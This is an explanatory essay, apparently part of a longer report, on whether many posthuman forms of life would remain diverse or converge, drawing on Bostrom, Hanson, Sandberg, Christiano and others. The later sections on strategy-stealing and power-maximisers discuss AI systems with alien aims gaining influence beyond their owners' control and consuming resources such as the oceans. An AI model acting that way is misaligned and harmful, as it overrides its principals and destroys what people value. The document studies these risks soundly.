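# Would a posthuman future of many forms of life stay diverse or converge?

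## The forms of life in question, and what "stable" and "convergent" mean

Technology may one day let people change their bodies and brains far more than medicine does now, or leave biology altogether and live as software. Other people would refuse all of it. Artificial intelligences with no human past might live beside both groups. Since the 1990s, a small literature in philosophy, economics and computer science has addressed whether many kinds of being could go on existing side by side, or whether competition, copying, merger or agreement would reduce them to a few and end leisure in the process. Because most of these beings do not exist, the literature relies on models, analogies with biology and economic history, and argument.

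Anders Sandberg, a researcher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, writes in The Conversation that H. G. Wells first imagined descendants with big brains and tiny bodies, and later speculated that humans could divide into two or more species. Wells's evolutionary models have not lasted, but Sandberg thinks the three options Wells considered still stand: humans go extinct, turn into several species, or change. Sandberg thinks turning into several species is the most likely.

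### The cast

Unchanged humans are people who keep roughly today's biology and abilities while others do not. Sandberg expects some people to refuse enhancement on principle and call themselves the "real humans", even if enhancement becomes as cheap and common as the mobile phone.

Enhanced biological people stay flesh and blood but use drugs, genetic changes or implants to think better, live longer or feel different. No single enhancement need take them out of the species, but after enough of them the most enhanced lineages could become posthuman, meaning that their capacities far exceed those of any present human. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "posthuman condition" in a different sense, to mean a level of technological or economic development that transforms human life. A society could reach it without anyone altering human nature.

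An upload is a mind that runs as software copied from the structure of a particular brain. The economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em", short for emulation. AIs built from scratch aren't modeled on any particular brain. The term "digital mind" covers both. People still dispute whether any AI is or could be conscious.

Joined minds are the hardest to picture. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, supposes that engineers learn to isolate the working parts of uploaded minds, such as those for arithmetic or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. The resulting complexes might be simpler than a person, or what he calls "vast colonies of modules". Companies and nation states already have people as parts, and most of us assume that a company feels nothing beyond what its staff feel. It is an open question whether a colony of modules would be more like a conscious being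 than a company is. It is also unclear whether a million merged minds would be one being, a million beings, or something that can't sensibly be counted.

### What uploading would involve

Bostrom breaks uploading into three steps. Technicians would first scan a brain in enough detail, perhaps by slicing preserved tissue and passing the slices under an array of microscopes. Image-processing software would then reconstruct the three-dimensional network of neurons, and researchers would combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, a powerful computer would run the combined model. If this worked, the result would have the original's memories and personality, and could inhabit a robot body or a virtual world.

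The scan would probably destroy the brain. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, researchers currently map a brain after death by fixing the tissue chemically, cutting it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and imaging each section with an electron microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, while an emulation has to reproduce the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may match the writer's style very well, but if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, its answer will most likely be made up, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. In this report,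 "upload" means an emulation.

Once a mind is software, some things that are fixed for humans become adjustable. The complete state of a running program is a pattern of numbers in memory, so anyone who can read the numbers can copy them and leave the original intact. Stopping the processor does no harm as long as the memory survives, so a digital mind could pause for a year and notice nothing. Its speed depends on the hardware and the efficiency of the code. Bostrom suggests that copying an upload might take minutes or hours, that the copy would have all the original's skills from the start, and that uploads might eventually run thousands or millions of times faster than a brain. The supply of computing power would limit their numbers. Changing the numbers in an upload's memory would be easy, but knowing which ones to change to make it calmer or more diligent requires an understanding of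 the brain that a good scan does not supply.

AIs built from scratch share all these properties. For most of the arguments about competition, the important distinction is therefore between software minds and biological minds, and uploads belong with AIs even though they began as people.

Uploading is hypothetical. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best human map so far covers about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. Roughly 16,000 cells have been identified there, and 104 neurons have been fully checked. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, puts emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish three to eight years off and a human one "likely a few decades away". A fly has about 140,000 neurons and a human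 86 billion.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed that it had connected a complete emulation of a fruit fly's brain to a virtual body, which walked, groomed and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model came from a 2024 paper and that the new part, the link to the body, was not yet public. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an account of the demonstration in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, raises a more basic reservation. A wiring map records which neurons touch and how many times, but not how strong the signal is at each contact or how learning changes it. The 2024 model therefore uses the same firing threshold and time constants for every neuron in the fly's brain, since nobody can measure them cell by cell. This is a respectable way to do neuroscience, and the model's predictions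 partly held up in living flies, but the result is far from a copy of a particular fly, let alone a particular person.

A working emulation also would not settle whether the upload is conscious or is the same person as the original. Those questions affect how good or bad a world of uploads would be, but the economic arguments mostly require only that an upload can do the work its original did.

### Three kinds of convergence

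Convergence means a fall in the number of kinds or in how evenly the population is divided among them. Ecologists often measure variety by an "effective number" of kinds: square each kind's share of the population, add up the squares, and divide one by the sum. Five kinds with a fifth of the population each give an effective number of 5. If one kind has 96% and the other four have 1% each, all five still exist, but the effective number is about 1.08, so for most purposes there is only one kind.

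We can apply the measure only after deciding what to count, and "convergence" can mean three different things here. Convergence of form means that beings become more alike in what they are made of and how their minds work. Convergence of way of life means that they become more alike in how they spend their time, and convergence of values means that they become more alike in what they care about.

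Humanity today is uniform in form but fairly diverse in the other two respects. We are all one species, but some of us are hermits and others are bond traders. One can imagine the same pattern in software, with every mind an upload on the same standard hardware, but some running monasteries and others casinos.

Different forms of life can also converge on a single way of life. In a scenario Bostrom titles "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the fittest way to live is ceaseless, repetitive labour, and humour, sport, art and friendship disappear because they no longer increase fitness. (Fitness here means only the rate at which a type increases its numbers or resources.) Enhanced people, uploads and AIs of many designs could all work every waking hour, and they would not have to want the same things. Bostrom allows that some agents might survive competition only by permanently suppressing their taste for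 leisure, which would leave a population with varied values and a single way of life.

Values might also converge while ways of living stay diverse. Beings with very different bodies and habits could agree that suffering is bad and promises bind, and still live as differently as before, particularly if they also agreed that variety is worth having. Interviewed by Laurenson (2020) in *The Mega-Diverse Coral Reef Future of Humanity*, Sandberg described a bet he had in mind. It was about whether humanity's descendants will still be arguing about ethics when they have spread so far through space that they begin to lose contact with one another, or will have worked out that there are, say, 17 fundamental systems that are self-consistent. Laurenson objected that this had already been tested, since one small tribe became many tribes with many cultures. Sandberg disagreed because humans are not that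 diverse and some universals have stayed the same for 50,000 years. Beings able to rewrite their own beliefs, or to share another's experiences directly, would be a much harder test. If he is right, the variety of human cultures is rather little evidence of what posthumans would agree on.

So an argument that efficient minds will end up with the same architecture does not show that they will give up leisure, and a proof that all rational beings share a morality would not show that there will be fewer species.

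### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Much of the worry concerns what Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents (from the Greek word for flourishing), conscious beings that spend part of their resources on things worth having for their own sake. He points out that saying less playful rivals "outcompete" them could mean two different things.

In the first, the eudaemonic agents go extinct because their rivals gradually obtain the resources they need to live. This is what usually happens when one organism outcompetes another in nature. In the second, the eudaemonic agents survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the population and of the world's wealth steadily shrinks.

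A group can get richer every year while its share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One takes holidays and writes poetry, and its wealth grows by 1% a year. The other reinvests everything and grows by 3%. After *t* years the poets' share of the total is 1 / (1 + (1.03/1.01)^*t*). After a century they are 2.7 times as rich as they were at the start, but their share has fallen from a half to about 12%. After five centuries they are about 145 times as rich and own about one part in 18,000 of the total. Any lasting gap in growth rates, however small, sends the slower-growing group's share towards zero.

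A future can therefore be stable in the first sense and unstable in the second. The poets survive as long as they keep what they own and it covers the cost of staying alive. Neither condition is guaranteed. Bostrom doubts that the eudaemonic agents could stop fitter rivals from expropriating them in the long run, though he grants that strictly enforced property rights might limit the damage to resources they did not already own. Growth at 3% also cannot continue forever. Once total wealth stops growing, a group's share can fall only if resources change hands, so the second kind of decline is also the beginning of the first.

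In The Conversation, Sandberg forecasts that in the year one million some humans will still look more or less like us, though there will be fewer of them than now, while trillions of artificial minds will run in data centres, most of which will orbit the Sun. He compares the remaining humans to the Amish, the traditionalist Christian communities whose way of life the surrounding United States makes possible and protects.

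Bostrom calls the second outcome a disaster even if nobody dies, because the fitter agents would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better purposes. But he also says that other kinds of agent may do good on balance if they enlarge the total, even as they reduce the eudaemonic share. He is concerned with the amount of resources eudaemonic agents have, compared with what they might have had. In the example above, the poets have lost nothing if the hard workers created all their extra wealth themselves, but they have lost a great deal if the hard workers got it by reaching unclaimed land first. Sandberg observes that someone whose idea of a good future is a peaceful village that carries on may not mind either way, so long as the village can function.

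"Stable" can describe a mixture of kinds or a particular kind. The mixture can last while particular kinds come and go, so variety might persist in a future without unchanged humans. Unchanged humans might also survive on a reserve in a world where everything else had become the same.

### The dispute

Sandberg told Laurenson that he dreams of "a Cambrian explosion of diversity", after the period over 500 million years ago when most of the major animal groups appeared. He pictures something like a coral reef, with bright fish, huge inert systems, creatures as big as whales and as small as worms, strange symbioses, and competition. He expects it to have predators, as reefs have moray eels, and he expects suffering to remain. He dreads an "attractor state", a condition that is easy to fall into and hard to leave, in which everything stays homogeneous permanently. Bostrom argues that unguided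 evolution could lead to such a state, eliminating every form of being we care about while complexity and intelligence kept increasing, and that only a power able to set rules for the whole world could prevent it. He does not claim that this will happen. He is arguing against the belief that evolution, having produced us, will go on producing things we would approve of. Both men would hate the uniform outcome, but they differ over how much variety would survive if nobody guided evolution.

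Researchers have held workshops on this question since 2025. David Duvenaud, who holds a chair at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, convened the first with colleagues on 14 July of that year (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine able to handle any intellectual problem a human can. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk there called "Can goodness compete?". According to an attendee's notes (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*), one of its themes was that values themselves put whoever holds them at a disadvantage, since an agent that will not lie or steal gives up some profitable moves. For the second workshop, in San Diego that December, Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture,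 and Governance*, asked participants to assume that people would be able to control advanced AI or align it with their aims. The organisers of the third, in Berkeley in May 2026, asked in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* whether any equilibria, states that the forces at work in them tend to maintain, would preserve human values that bring no competitive advantage.

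## Why bodies, minds and ways of life would diverge

Competition can only select among kinds of beings that already exist, and so far there is only one kind of person. Writers who expect many more kinds usually have a mechanism in mind, but these mechanisms often differ and do not all produce the same sort of variety.

### Wanting different things, or nothing

Morphological freedom is the right to alter one's own body or to leave it alone. Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, derives it from more familiar rights. People have a right to seek happiness, but they disagree about what happiness is, and they can act on their own view of it only if they control their own bodies. The right to freedom therefore covers dyeing one's hair, changing one's sex and, because thinking depends on the brain, changing one's brain. Morphological freedom is a negative right, meaning that others must not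 force or prevent a change but don't have to help with it.

Sandberg expects people to use the freedom to modify themselves in different ways because they differ in temperament, though that freedom would also let them all choose the same thing. Some will take up any new means of self-expression despite danger or disapproval. Others will decline, in some cases because everyone else has accepted, since going without an enhancement makes a person stand out more as it becomes more popular.

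He also worries about who decides. He imagines a health official who wants to cure every disability to save money. Many disabled people would welcome a cure, but others have built their identity around living without one and may take the suggestion as an attack on their dignity. An official's mistake would affect a whole population, while one person's bad choice mostly harms that person. Leaving the choice to individuals therefore protects variety even if they choose no better than officials would.

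This is a good argument that somebody will always refuse, but a much weaker one about how many people will. If 1% of people refuse an enhancement that everyone else adopts, the effective number of kinds is only 1.02. Nielsen, in *Transhumanism and Adaptive Radiation*, expects those who avoid all enhancement to become a smaller and smaller part of the population over the generations. He expects variety to come instead from the number of separate decisions people make. He thinks some people would choose to live forever and others would not. People will also decide about each human limitation separately, in his view, keeping some and removing others, so each new option will divide them again.

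### Changes that alter the next choice

Sandberg thinks people's ideals change as they change, so self-transformation has no natural end. If desires stayed fixed, a person with full control over her body would change until she was satisfied and then stop.

Suppose one of two sisters likes music slightly more than the other and pays for sharper hearing. Music becomes more rewarding, which gives her a reason to want a better memory for sound. After that, she may find most conversation unsatisfying. Her sister, who never cared enough about music to sharpen her hearing, has no such reason to improve her memory. If each round of changes widens the gap between them by 10%, the gap after 50 rounds is about 117 times its original size.

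If each round instead narrowed the gap by 10%, about half of one percent of it would remain after 50 rounds. This could happen if people who start out different reach the same mental states and then stop changing. Someone who makes herself more content, for example, may see no reason to change anything else, so people who began very differently might end up equally placid. A mind might also refuse any edit likely to change what it cares about, which would preserve existing differences without adding to them. Nobody has evidence on which of these effects would be strongest, because nobody can yet rewrite their own desires precisely. Sandberg's case for morphological freedom doesn't settle the matter, since he limits it to informed, consenting adults and sets aside as a hard case deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems, the changes that could drive people apart fastest.

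Nielsen expects some of the earliest splits to happen within families. Parents will enhance a child hoping to give it a better start, and the child will begin so far ahead of them that it has little use for the family's beliefs, including those that made the parents want to enhance it. In his interview with Laurenson, Sandberg imagines a future being with "Consciousness Prime", a quality as important to it as consciousness is to us. The being tells humans how sad it is that they lack the thing that makes life worth living, and they have no way to check whether it is right.

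### What software allows

Copying a software mind avoids several restrictions of biological inheritance. A child inherits a mixture of genes from two parents of the same species and none of what they have learned, and every intermediate stage in a lineage has to survive and breed. A copied mind keeps what the original learned, and an engineer can try out changes on the copy. Hanson (2016) argues in *The Age of Em* that uploads could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of experienced time, so a mind need not lose much more than a few minutes of memory when an experiment fails. If Bostrom is right that engineers could connect working parts from different minds, a mind could also acquire a faculty from one that shares no recent ancestor with it, which no animal can do.

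Hanson does not expect much of this. He assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when uploads arrive, so people can make a limited set of useful adjustments to a mind but cannot reorganise it. Uploads might enlarge or shrink particular brain regions. They might lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting, but they are unlikely to lose any major human capacity entirely. Hanson treats the merging of minds as a variation on his main scenario. Nearly all his uploads have personalities within or near the present human range, but they differ a great deal in wealth, speed, size and how far others can read their thoughts. Copies of one person drift apart as they have different experiences, and newly copied teams soon develop cultures of their own. Hanson therefore predicts much more variety in ways of life than in form.

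AIs built from scratch could differ in form much more. Hanson mostly leaves them out by assuming that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrive. That now looks unlikely, because human emulation is probably decades away and AI systems already do a good deal of professional work. If AIs built from scratch come first, the human range will not limit the variety of software minds, though people may not have a reason to build very different ones.

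### Living at different speeds

To a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human, one calendar day would feel like 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years. A ten-minute phone call with a human would feel like nearly a week, and a human friend's eight hours of sleep like eleven months. Chaucer wrote about six centuries ago, and most of us now need help to read his English. A community of these fast minds would live through six centuries in a little over seven months.

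Hanson takes 1,000 times human speed as typical for an upload. In the book's *Introduction* he gives a plausible range from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, with the cost of running a mind proportional to its speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* describes some uploads living whole lifetimes while others get started on a single thought. At the extremes the gap is even larger, since a thought that takes a human one second would take the slowest upload over eleven days, and in that time the fastest would live through more than 31,000 years.

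Hanson predicts that uploads would cluster at a few standard speeds within this range, each about eight times faster than the one below, because uploads who often talk to each other gain from running at the same speed. The typical upload would be roughly three steps above human speed, and the fastest mind about thirteen steps above the slowest. Each speed class would have its own culture and perhaps its own part of the city, and Hanson suggests that visiting another speed's culture would be an exotic holiday. Bosses and software engineers would run faster than other workers, and faster uploads would have higher status. Giving every upload an equal vote would work badly, though Hanson thinks that weighting votes by speed might work. He lists speed with age, sex, wealth and region among the things that would divide the population.

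Faster minds would also have to be closer together to talk comfortably. Hanson says that typical uploads would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet naturally in virtual reality. A human reaction takes roughly a tenth of a second, so a mind running 1,000 times faster would react in about a ten-thousandth of a second, just long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back.

The engineer Keith Henson draws a more extreme conclusion, which Hanson discusses in the Overcoming Bias post *Henson On Ems*. Henson thinks uploads will run a million times faster than humans and that a society breaks up once its members cannot converse without a noticeable pause. At that speed, keeping pauses under two experienced seconds limits a community to about 300 metres across, so he imagines separate cultures of some 30 million minds, each in its own sphere cooled by the ocean. Hanson objects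 that most uploads could not afford to run that fast. He also doubts that pauses in conversation determine the size of a culture, since people kept cultures together when messages took weeks, and there are many cultures today even though almost anyone can talk to anyone without much delay.

The history supports Hanson's side, but it also slightly weakens his case for separate speed cultures, because if slow letters could keep a culture united, slow replies might too. Minds could also work around a difference in speed. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that a slow upload could move temporarily to faster hardware for a conversation, as managers might do to meet with a very fast boss. A reader of the blog proposed that a fast mind could run a slower thread of itself to talk to slow minds, or split into copies that later rejoin.

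These devices make conversation possible, but uploads running at different speeds still live through different amounts of time between meetings. A slow upload who speeds up for a meeting has lived one day since the last one, while a fast upload has lived nearly three years. Separation by speed is still easy to undo, because an upload can change speed class by changing hardware. Members of different classes might even be copies of the same person. Unchanged humans, however, cannot speed up at all, so a human who wants company among fast minds depends on those minds being willing to slow down.

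### The comparison with adaptive radiation

In adaptive radiation, one lineage splits into separate species as it spreads into many unoccupied ways of living. The standard example is Darwin's finches, which descend from one ancestral population and now have beaks suited to different foods. Nielsen thinks humanity will diverge in the same way, on a much larger scale. In his view, living on one planet in one kind of body has forced human societies towards similar solutions. Once technology removes those limits, people will be able to choose their bodies and surroundings, and their histories will branch. He calls this the "Great Voluntaristic Divergence", and expects the distances between inhabited worlds to isolate populations as the sea isolates those on islands. He thinks other animals will diverge too, since people will enhance their pets, their livestock and the animals they hunt, and will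 invent new species.

The comparison is right that new opportunities encourage divergence. Adaptive radiations tend to follow the opening of new territory, and almost nobody lives in low gravity, deep oceans or data centres at present. Biologists have even watched bacteria split into specialists in laboratory flasks that offered unfilled niches.

But finches diverge because they cannot share their improvements. A bird on one island cannot get a better beak that evolved on another, and after long enough apart the two populations can no longer interbreed. Software minds on the same network could copy a useful trait from any lineage that had it, and people with good enough genetic technology could do much the same. A finch also has to keep the beak it hatched with, so birds with different beaks do best on different foods. An upload could switch from a robot body on the seabed to another in orbit.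 One kind of mind could therefore fill many habitats without splitting into several kinds.

Nielsen himself mentions a closer precedent than the finches. Human beings spread into every major habitat on Earth mainly by changing their clothes, tools and customs, and remained one species. If posthumans spread the same way, they would have many cultures but few kinds of body. Nielsen can reply that the technologies he has in mind, unlike clothes and tools, alter the body itself. That would make the finch analogy strongest for biological settlers on worlds that have little contact with each other, and weakest for software minds that share a network.

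### Whether free people would choose alike

Wesley Smith, a lawyer and critic of transhumanism (the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits), predicts the opposite. *Diversity and Similarity of Future Persons* (Cannon, 2007) quotes him as saying that transhumanism would probably result in "stultifying sameness". He thinks that popular culture already pushes people towards one look, and that enhancement would let them achieve it. Sandberg reports that the bioethicist Leon Kass fears that sanitised clones out of *Brave New World* will replace present humans.

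Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist, denies that most transhumanists want wild differences. He argues that people need some things in common to communicate and some differences to be individuals. He grants that variety might decline, but hopes we will find ways to avoid complete uniformity, since most of us do not want it. As evidence he offers Second Life, an online world whose users design their own bodies. He says that games show what people most deeply want, even though Smith would call this one just a game.

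Cannon's reply overlooks that people can become alike without anyone wanting uniformity, as when a million people each choose a straight nose for their own reasons. Second Life is also weak evidence. Cannon gives no count of how varied its bodies are, nobody there loses a job over an odd one, and a new virtual body leaves the user's mind as it was. Smith had already presented Second Life in First Things as a story of why transhumanism will not cure what ails the human condition.

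Smith could be right about traits that people value for outranking others, rather than traits that are good in themselves. Height is partly valued for rank. If everyone grew ten centimetres to gain the advantages of being tall, the ranking would stay the same and nobody would gain them. Yet each person would have a reason to grow, so everyone would have a reason to change in the same direction. Traits that win on a shared scale are therefore the most likely to make people alike, and competing for them can take a great deal of effort. Competition for rank doesn't always have this effect, because in fields such as fashion and art people compete to be unusual, and copying the winner defeats the purpose.

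Traits that are good in themselves also fall into two groups. Nearly everyone would choose resistance to cancer, because it is useful however many other people have it. People would differ over perfect pitch, a taste for solitude or the ability to navigate by echo, because these are good for some lives and useless or annoying in others. Convergence on health need not reduce variety much, and it gives people more years to become unlike each other. Cannon makes the related point that the characteristics people share and those that distinguish them can increase at the same time.

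By the measure of variety introduced earlier, a population can remain diverse even if most people make the same choice on each trait. Suppose there are 30 optional traits, and nine people in ten make the same choice on each. Each trait alone has an effective number of about 1.2, which looks like the sameness Smith predicts. But if people decide about each trait independently, only about 4% of them will make the popular choice all 30 times, and the effective number of combinations is about 385. If nine people in ten instead buy the same complete package, the effective number falls to about 1.2 again, even if no two of the remaining people are alike. Smith's prediction therefore depends less on how popular each trait is than on whether people choose traits separately or as a complete package.

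## How selection works among minds that can copy themselves

People's choices decide which kinds of being exist at the start, but how common each kind later becomes depends on how fast it grows. Biologists have a very general theory of this, in which selection requires variation (members of a population differ), inheritance (their successors tend to share those differences), and unequal growth (some variants increase their numbers or resources faster than others). When all three are present, the faster-growing variants make up more and more of the population, even if nobody intends this and nobody dies.

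Genes are only one way to meet these conditions. Firms that imitate each other's methods can meet them, and so can religions whose members raise their children in the faith. Software minds would meet them unusually well, because a copy inherits everything. If a driven woman uploads her mind, every copy starts out as driven as she is, and if she wants more copies of herself, each copy starts out wanting more copies too.

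### What a small gap does over time

Suppose two types hold resources that grow at steady rates. After *t* years, each type has its starting amount multiplied by e^(rate × *t*), where e is about 2.718. The ratio of the slower type's resources to the faster type's is therefore its starting value multiplied by e^(−*st*), where *s* is the gap between the two rates. Starting from the same shares, two types growing at 10% and 8% a year go through the same changes in share as two growing at 3% and 1%.

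Suppose every investment returns 10% a year and there are two types of investor. Reinvestors put the whole return back, so their resources grow 10% a year. Spenders use a fifth of their return to live well, so their resources grow 8% a year. The spenders start with 99% of all resources.

| Year | Spenders' share | Their holdings if total resources can grow without limit (start = 1) | Their holdings if total resources are fixed (start = 1) |
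|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | about 3,000 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 64% | about 9 million | 0.65 |
| 230 | 50% | about 100 million | 0.50 |
| 300 | 20% | about 26 billion | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.45% | about 2 × 10^17 | 0.005 |

(These figures assume that growth compounds continuously. If it compounded once a year, the halfway point would come about 20 years later.)

The spenders lose six percentage points in the first century and about 45 in the third. Someone looking at the statistics in the first century could reasonably conclude that little was changing.

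If growth is unlimited, the spenders get richer every year even as their share falls, like the poets in the earlier example, but no physical economy could grow by the amounts in the third column. If the total is fixed, competition for the same land and energy lowers both growth rates equally until the average is zero, so the gap stays at two points. The spenders shrink by only 0.02% a year at first, because they own nearly everything. They shrink by 1% a year when they own half, and by nearly 2% once they are rare.

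Expanding into space would delay this but not prevent it. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation spreading in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate that rises only with the square of time. If the spenders' share keeps falling exponentially, their holdings will eventually fall too.

Two assumptions in the example matter a great deal later. The first is the 10% return. The gap equals the fraction of the return that is spent multiplied by the return, so it narrows when returns fall. If investments earned 1% instead, spending a fifth of the return would open a gap of only 0.2 percentage points, and the spenders would take about 2,300 years to fall to half. The second assumption, in the fixed-total column, is that resources can change hands. An owner who spends only her income, never sells and is never robbed or taxed will keep what she has, however thrifty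 her neighbours are.

### Why the present is a poor guide

People in rich countries don't behave as though they were competing to multiply. Bostrom attributes this to an evolutionary disequilibrium in human nature, meaning that our inclinations evolved in other conditions and don't maximise our descendants today. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks, but hardly any man does. Many couples have far fewer children than they could support. The desire for sex and a fondness for children used to produce large families without anyone wanting descendants in the abstract, but contraception now lets people have sex without having children.

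If technology and society somehow stayed as they are, he expects that evolution would restore it. People might come to want descendants for their own sake, or develop an instinctive dislike of birth control. Cultural change could have this effect sooner than genetic change. He gives the example of the Hutterites, a Christian group opposed to all birth control, whose women had nine children on average, according to a study published in 1953. A high birth rate only helps a way of life spread if enough of the children stay in it, but the example shows that parents can pass on an attitude that promotes population growth without any genetic change.

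For two centuries average income has risen because economies have grown faster than populations. This depends on two limits on population growth. Most people do not want as many children as possible, and biology would slow them down if they did, since a couple can produce only about one child a year and the child needs about fifteen years to mature. Bostrom thinks it would be naive to assume that economies will keep outgrowing populations once these limits are gone.

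Copying removes the biological limit on how fast a population can grow, because a copy is an adult from the start. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads could double in days or less. Copying also makes a limited desire to reproduce a much less reliable check on growth. Suppose that one upload in a million wants as many copies of itself as possible and the rest want none. If it and its copies double every week, they will outnumber everyone else in 20 weeks, so the typical attitude in the original population hardly matters. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could.

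The copies would need hardware to run on, and nobody could build it that fast. After the first few weeks, a lineage could grow only as fast as it could buy, earn or seize computing power, which brings back the arithmetic of the spenders and reinvestors. Nor could a generous welfare state rescue the situation for long. Bostrom argues that a guaranteed minimum income for every upload, combined with unlimited copying, would bankrupt any government even if its economy grew spectacularly. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until minds could no longer afford to copy themselves often. (How much leisure would survive at that income is a separate question.)

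He adds that selection can have effects before it has had time to act. A society that foresees losing to harder-working rivals may cut back on the things it values while it is still ahead. The spenders in the example still own 93% of everything after a century, but any of them who can work out the long-term result might give up their way of life in the first year, so it could disappear even though everyone who had practised it survived.

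### Saving now and enjoying later

The strongest reply to Bostrom relies on the same foresight. If the spenders know that spending will ruin them, they can keep their 99% by reinvesting everything until the competition ends, and then spend it, without ever changing their aims.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applies the idea to humans and machines in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever strategy an AI with alien aims might use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use a matching strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence, which they could later use for whatever they turn out to want. The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move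 and then follow the same strategy. The proof depends on both players having the same kinds of move, and most objections to strategy-stealing deny that this holds outside games.

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano argued that evolution does not favour selfishness as such, because anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive, acquire resources and defend them. Suppose he wants a universe full of happy people and you want one full of copies of yourself. He would be foolish to start by making people happy while you expanded unopposed. Instead, he would gather resources as you do, or organise others to stop you, and make people happy afterwards.

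History doesn't look like this, for two reasons, according to Christiano. First, animals do not plan far ahead, so one that eats and mates because it wants to will leave more descendants than one that would have to work out why it should. Natural selection has therefore produced animals that directly want what helps them multiply. Similarly, organisations that value expansion for itself find it easier to expand than those that would have to treat it as a means. Second, humans cannot copy their values. Children form their own views, and a foundation can grow only by hiring people, so its aims drift over time towards those of the people available to hire. A machine that could plan over centuries and give its successors exactly its own aims would have neither problem.

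Among agents like that, he thinks, selection would favor patience. Patient investors end up with most of the money, and people who care what government looks like in a hundred years will give up victories now to shape it. A thousand years from now, the most influential agents would be the ones whose aims had always concerned the distant future, while desires about one's own near future would have lost nearly all their influence. This would be a limited convergence of values, since the survivors would all care about the long term but could want very different things from it.

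Strategy-stealing does less to protect variety in ways of life. While the race continues, a hedonist who is saving up behaves just like a miser, as does a monk saving to endow a monastery. Bostrom's warning about giving things up early and Christiano's reply describe the same behaviour but differ on whether anyone would get back what they gave up.

In comments on Christiano's post, the cryptographer Wei Dai objected that most people care mainly about the near future. If only part of humanity's wealth goes towards long-term aims, an AI that cares only about the long term begins with an advantage. Christiano had described this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics. Dai replied that a one-time loss could still be most of the future's value, particularly if people would decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the long term.

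Dai also pointed out that you cannot steal a strategy you do not understand. People will mostly compete through AI systems that act for them. If such a system does only what its owner can follow and approve, the owner's mistakes will hold it back against rivals that have no such owner. Christiano answered that the owner need not choose the strategy, and could instead tell the system to acquire flexible influence and keep it under the owner's control. Other AI systems could help judge whether it is doing so. This seems right, but that judgment then becomes the difficult part. Christiano worries that people will hand their resources to systems that do not share their aims because doing so seems like a good idea at the time, and he counts this as another way for strategy-stealing to fail.

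Bostrom has another reason to doubt that private saving would be enough. A million people may all want minds to flourish in the far future, but each knows that one person's savings will make no noticeable difference, so each spends the money on something else. This free-rider problem affects the altruists on whom Christiano's optimism mostly depends, though not savers who want to enjoy the proceeds themselves.

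### Rivals who want growth for its own sake

Joe Carlsmith, who gave a longer, public version of his workshop talk in San Francisco in July 2025, thinks that people often confuse two problems. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. For example, two countries that fear each other both build large arsenals, although both would rather have small ones and spend the savings on something else. Neither wants the race, so they can end it with an agreement if each can check that the other is keeping it, though that can be extremely difficult. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

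The other problem arises when an agent's aims give it an advantage that others cannot copy. His main example is an agent that wants growth and resources for their own sake. He called such agents "locusts" in the talk but regretted the word, because it implies they are pests, and suggested "power-maximisers" instead.

Suppose a power-maximiser reaches a new galaxy and can reach the next one slightly sooner by burning nearly everything in this one. Humans would not want to do that, and neither would a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, because it would have no metal left to make them. The humans and the machine want very different things, but they could agree to travel more slowly. The power-maximiser has no reason to join the agreement, since the burning destroys nothing it cares about. The humans could copy its strategy, but even if they won the race, they would have burned nearly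 everything in the galaxies they reached.

The same thing could happen on Earth. Suppose the fastest way to expand computing power is to cover the land with machines and cool them with the oceans until the water is too hot for life. A power-maximiser could do this, but a group that wanted to build up resources first and enjoy the company of living people, forests and whales later could not, because none would be left.

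How serious this is depends on how much waste the most competitive strategy requires. If an agent can travel at almost the highest possible speed using a tiny part of each galaxy, it can keep pace with the power-maximiser and still have nearly everything left to use. Strategy-stealing then works well even against a rival that values growth. It fails badly if the last 1% of speed uses up most of a galaxy and also decides who gets the next one. Carlsmith says he is not an expert on the physics of space travel, and that some people who have thought about it are much less worried than he is.

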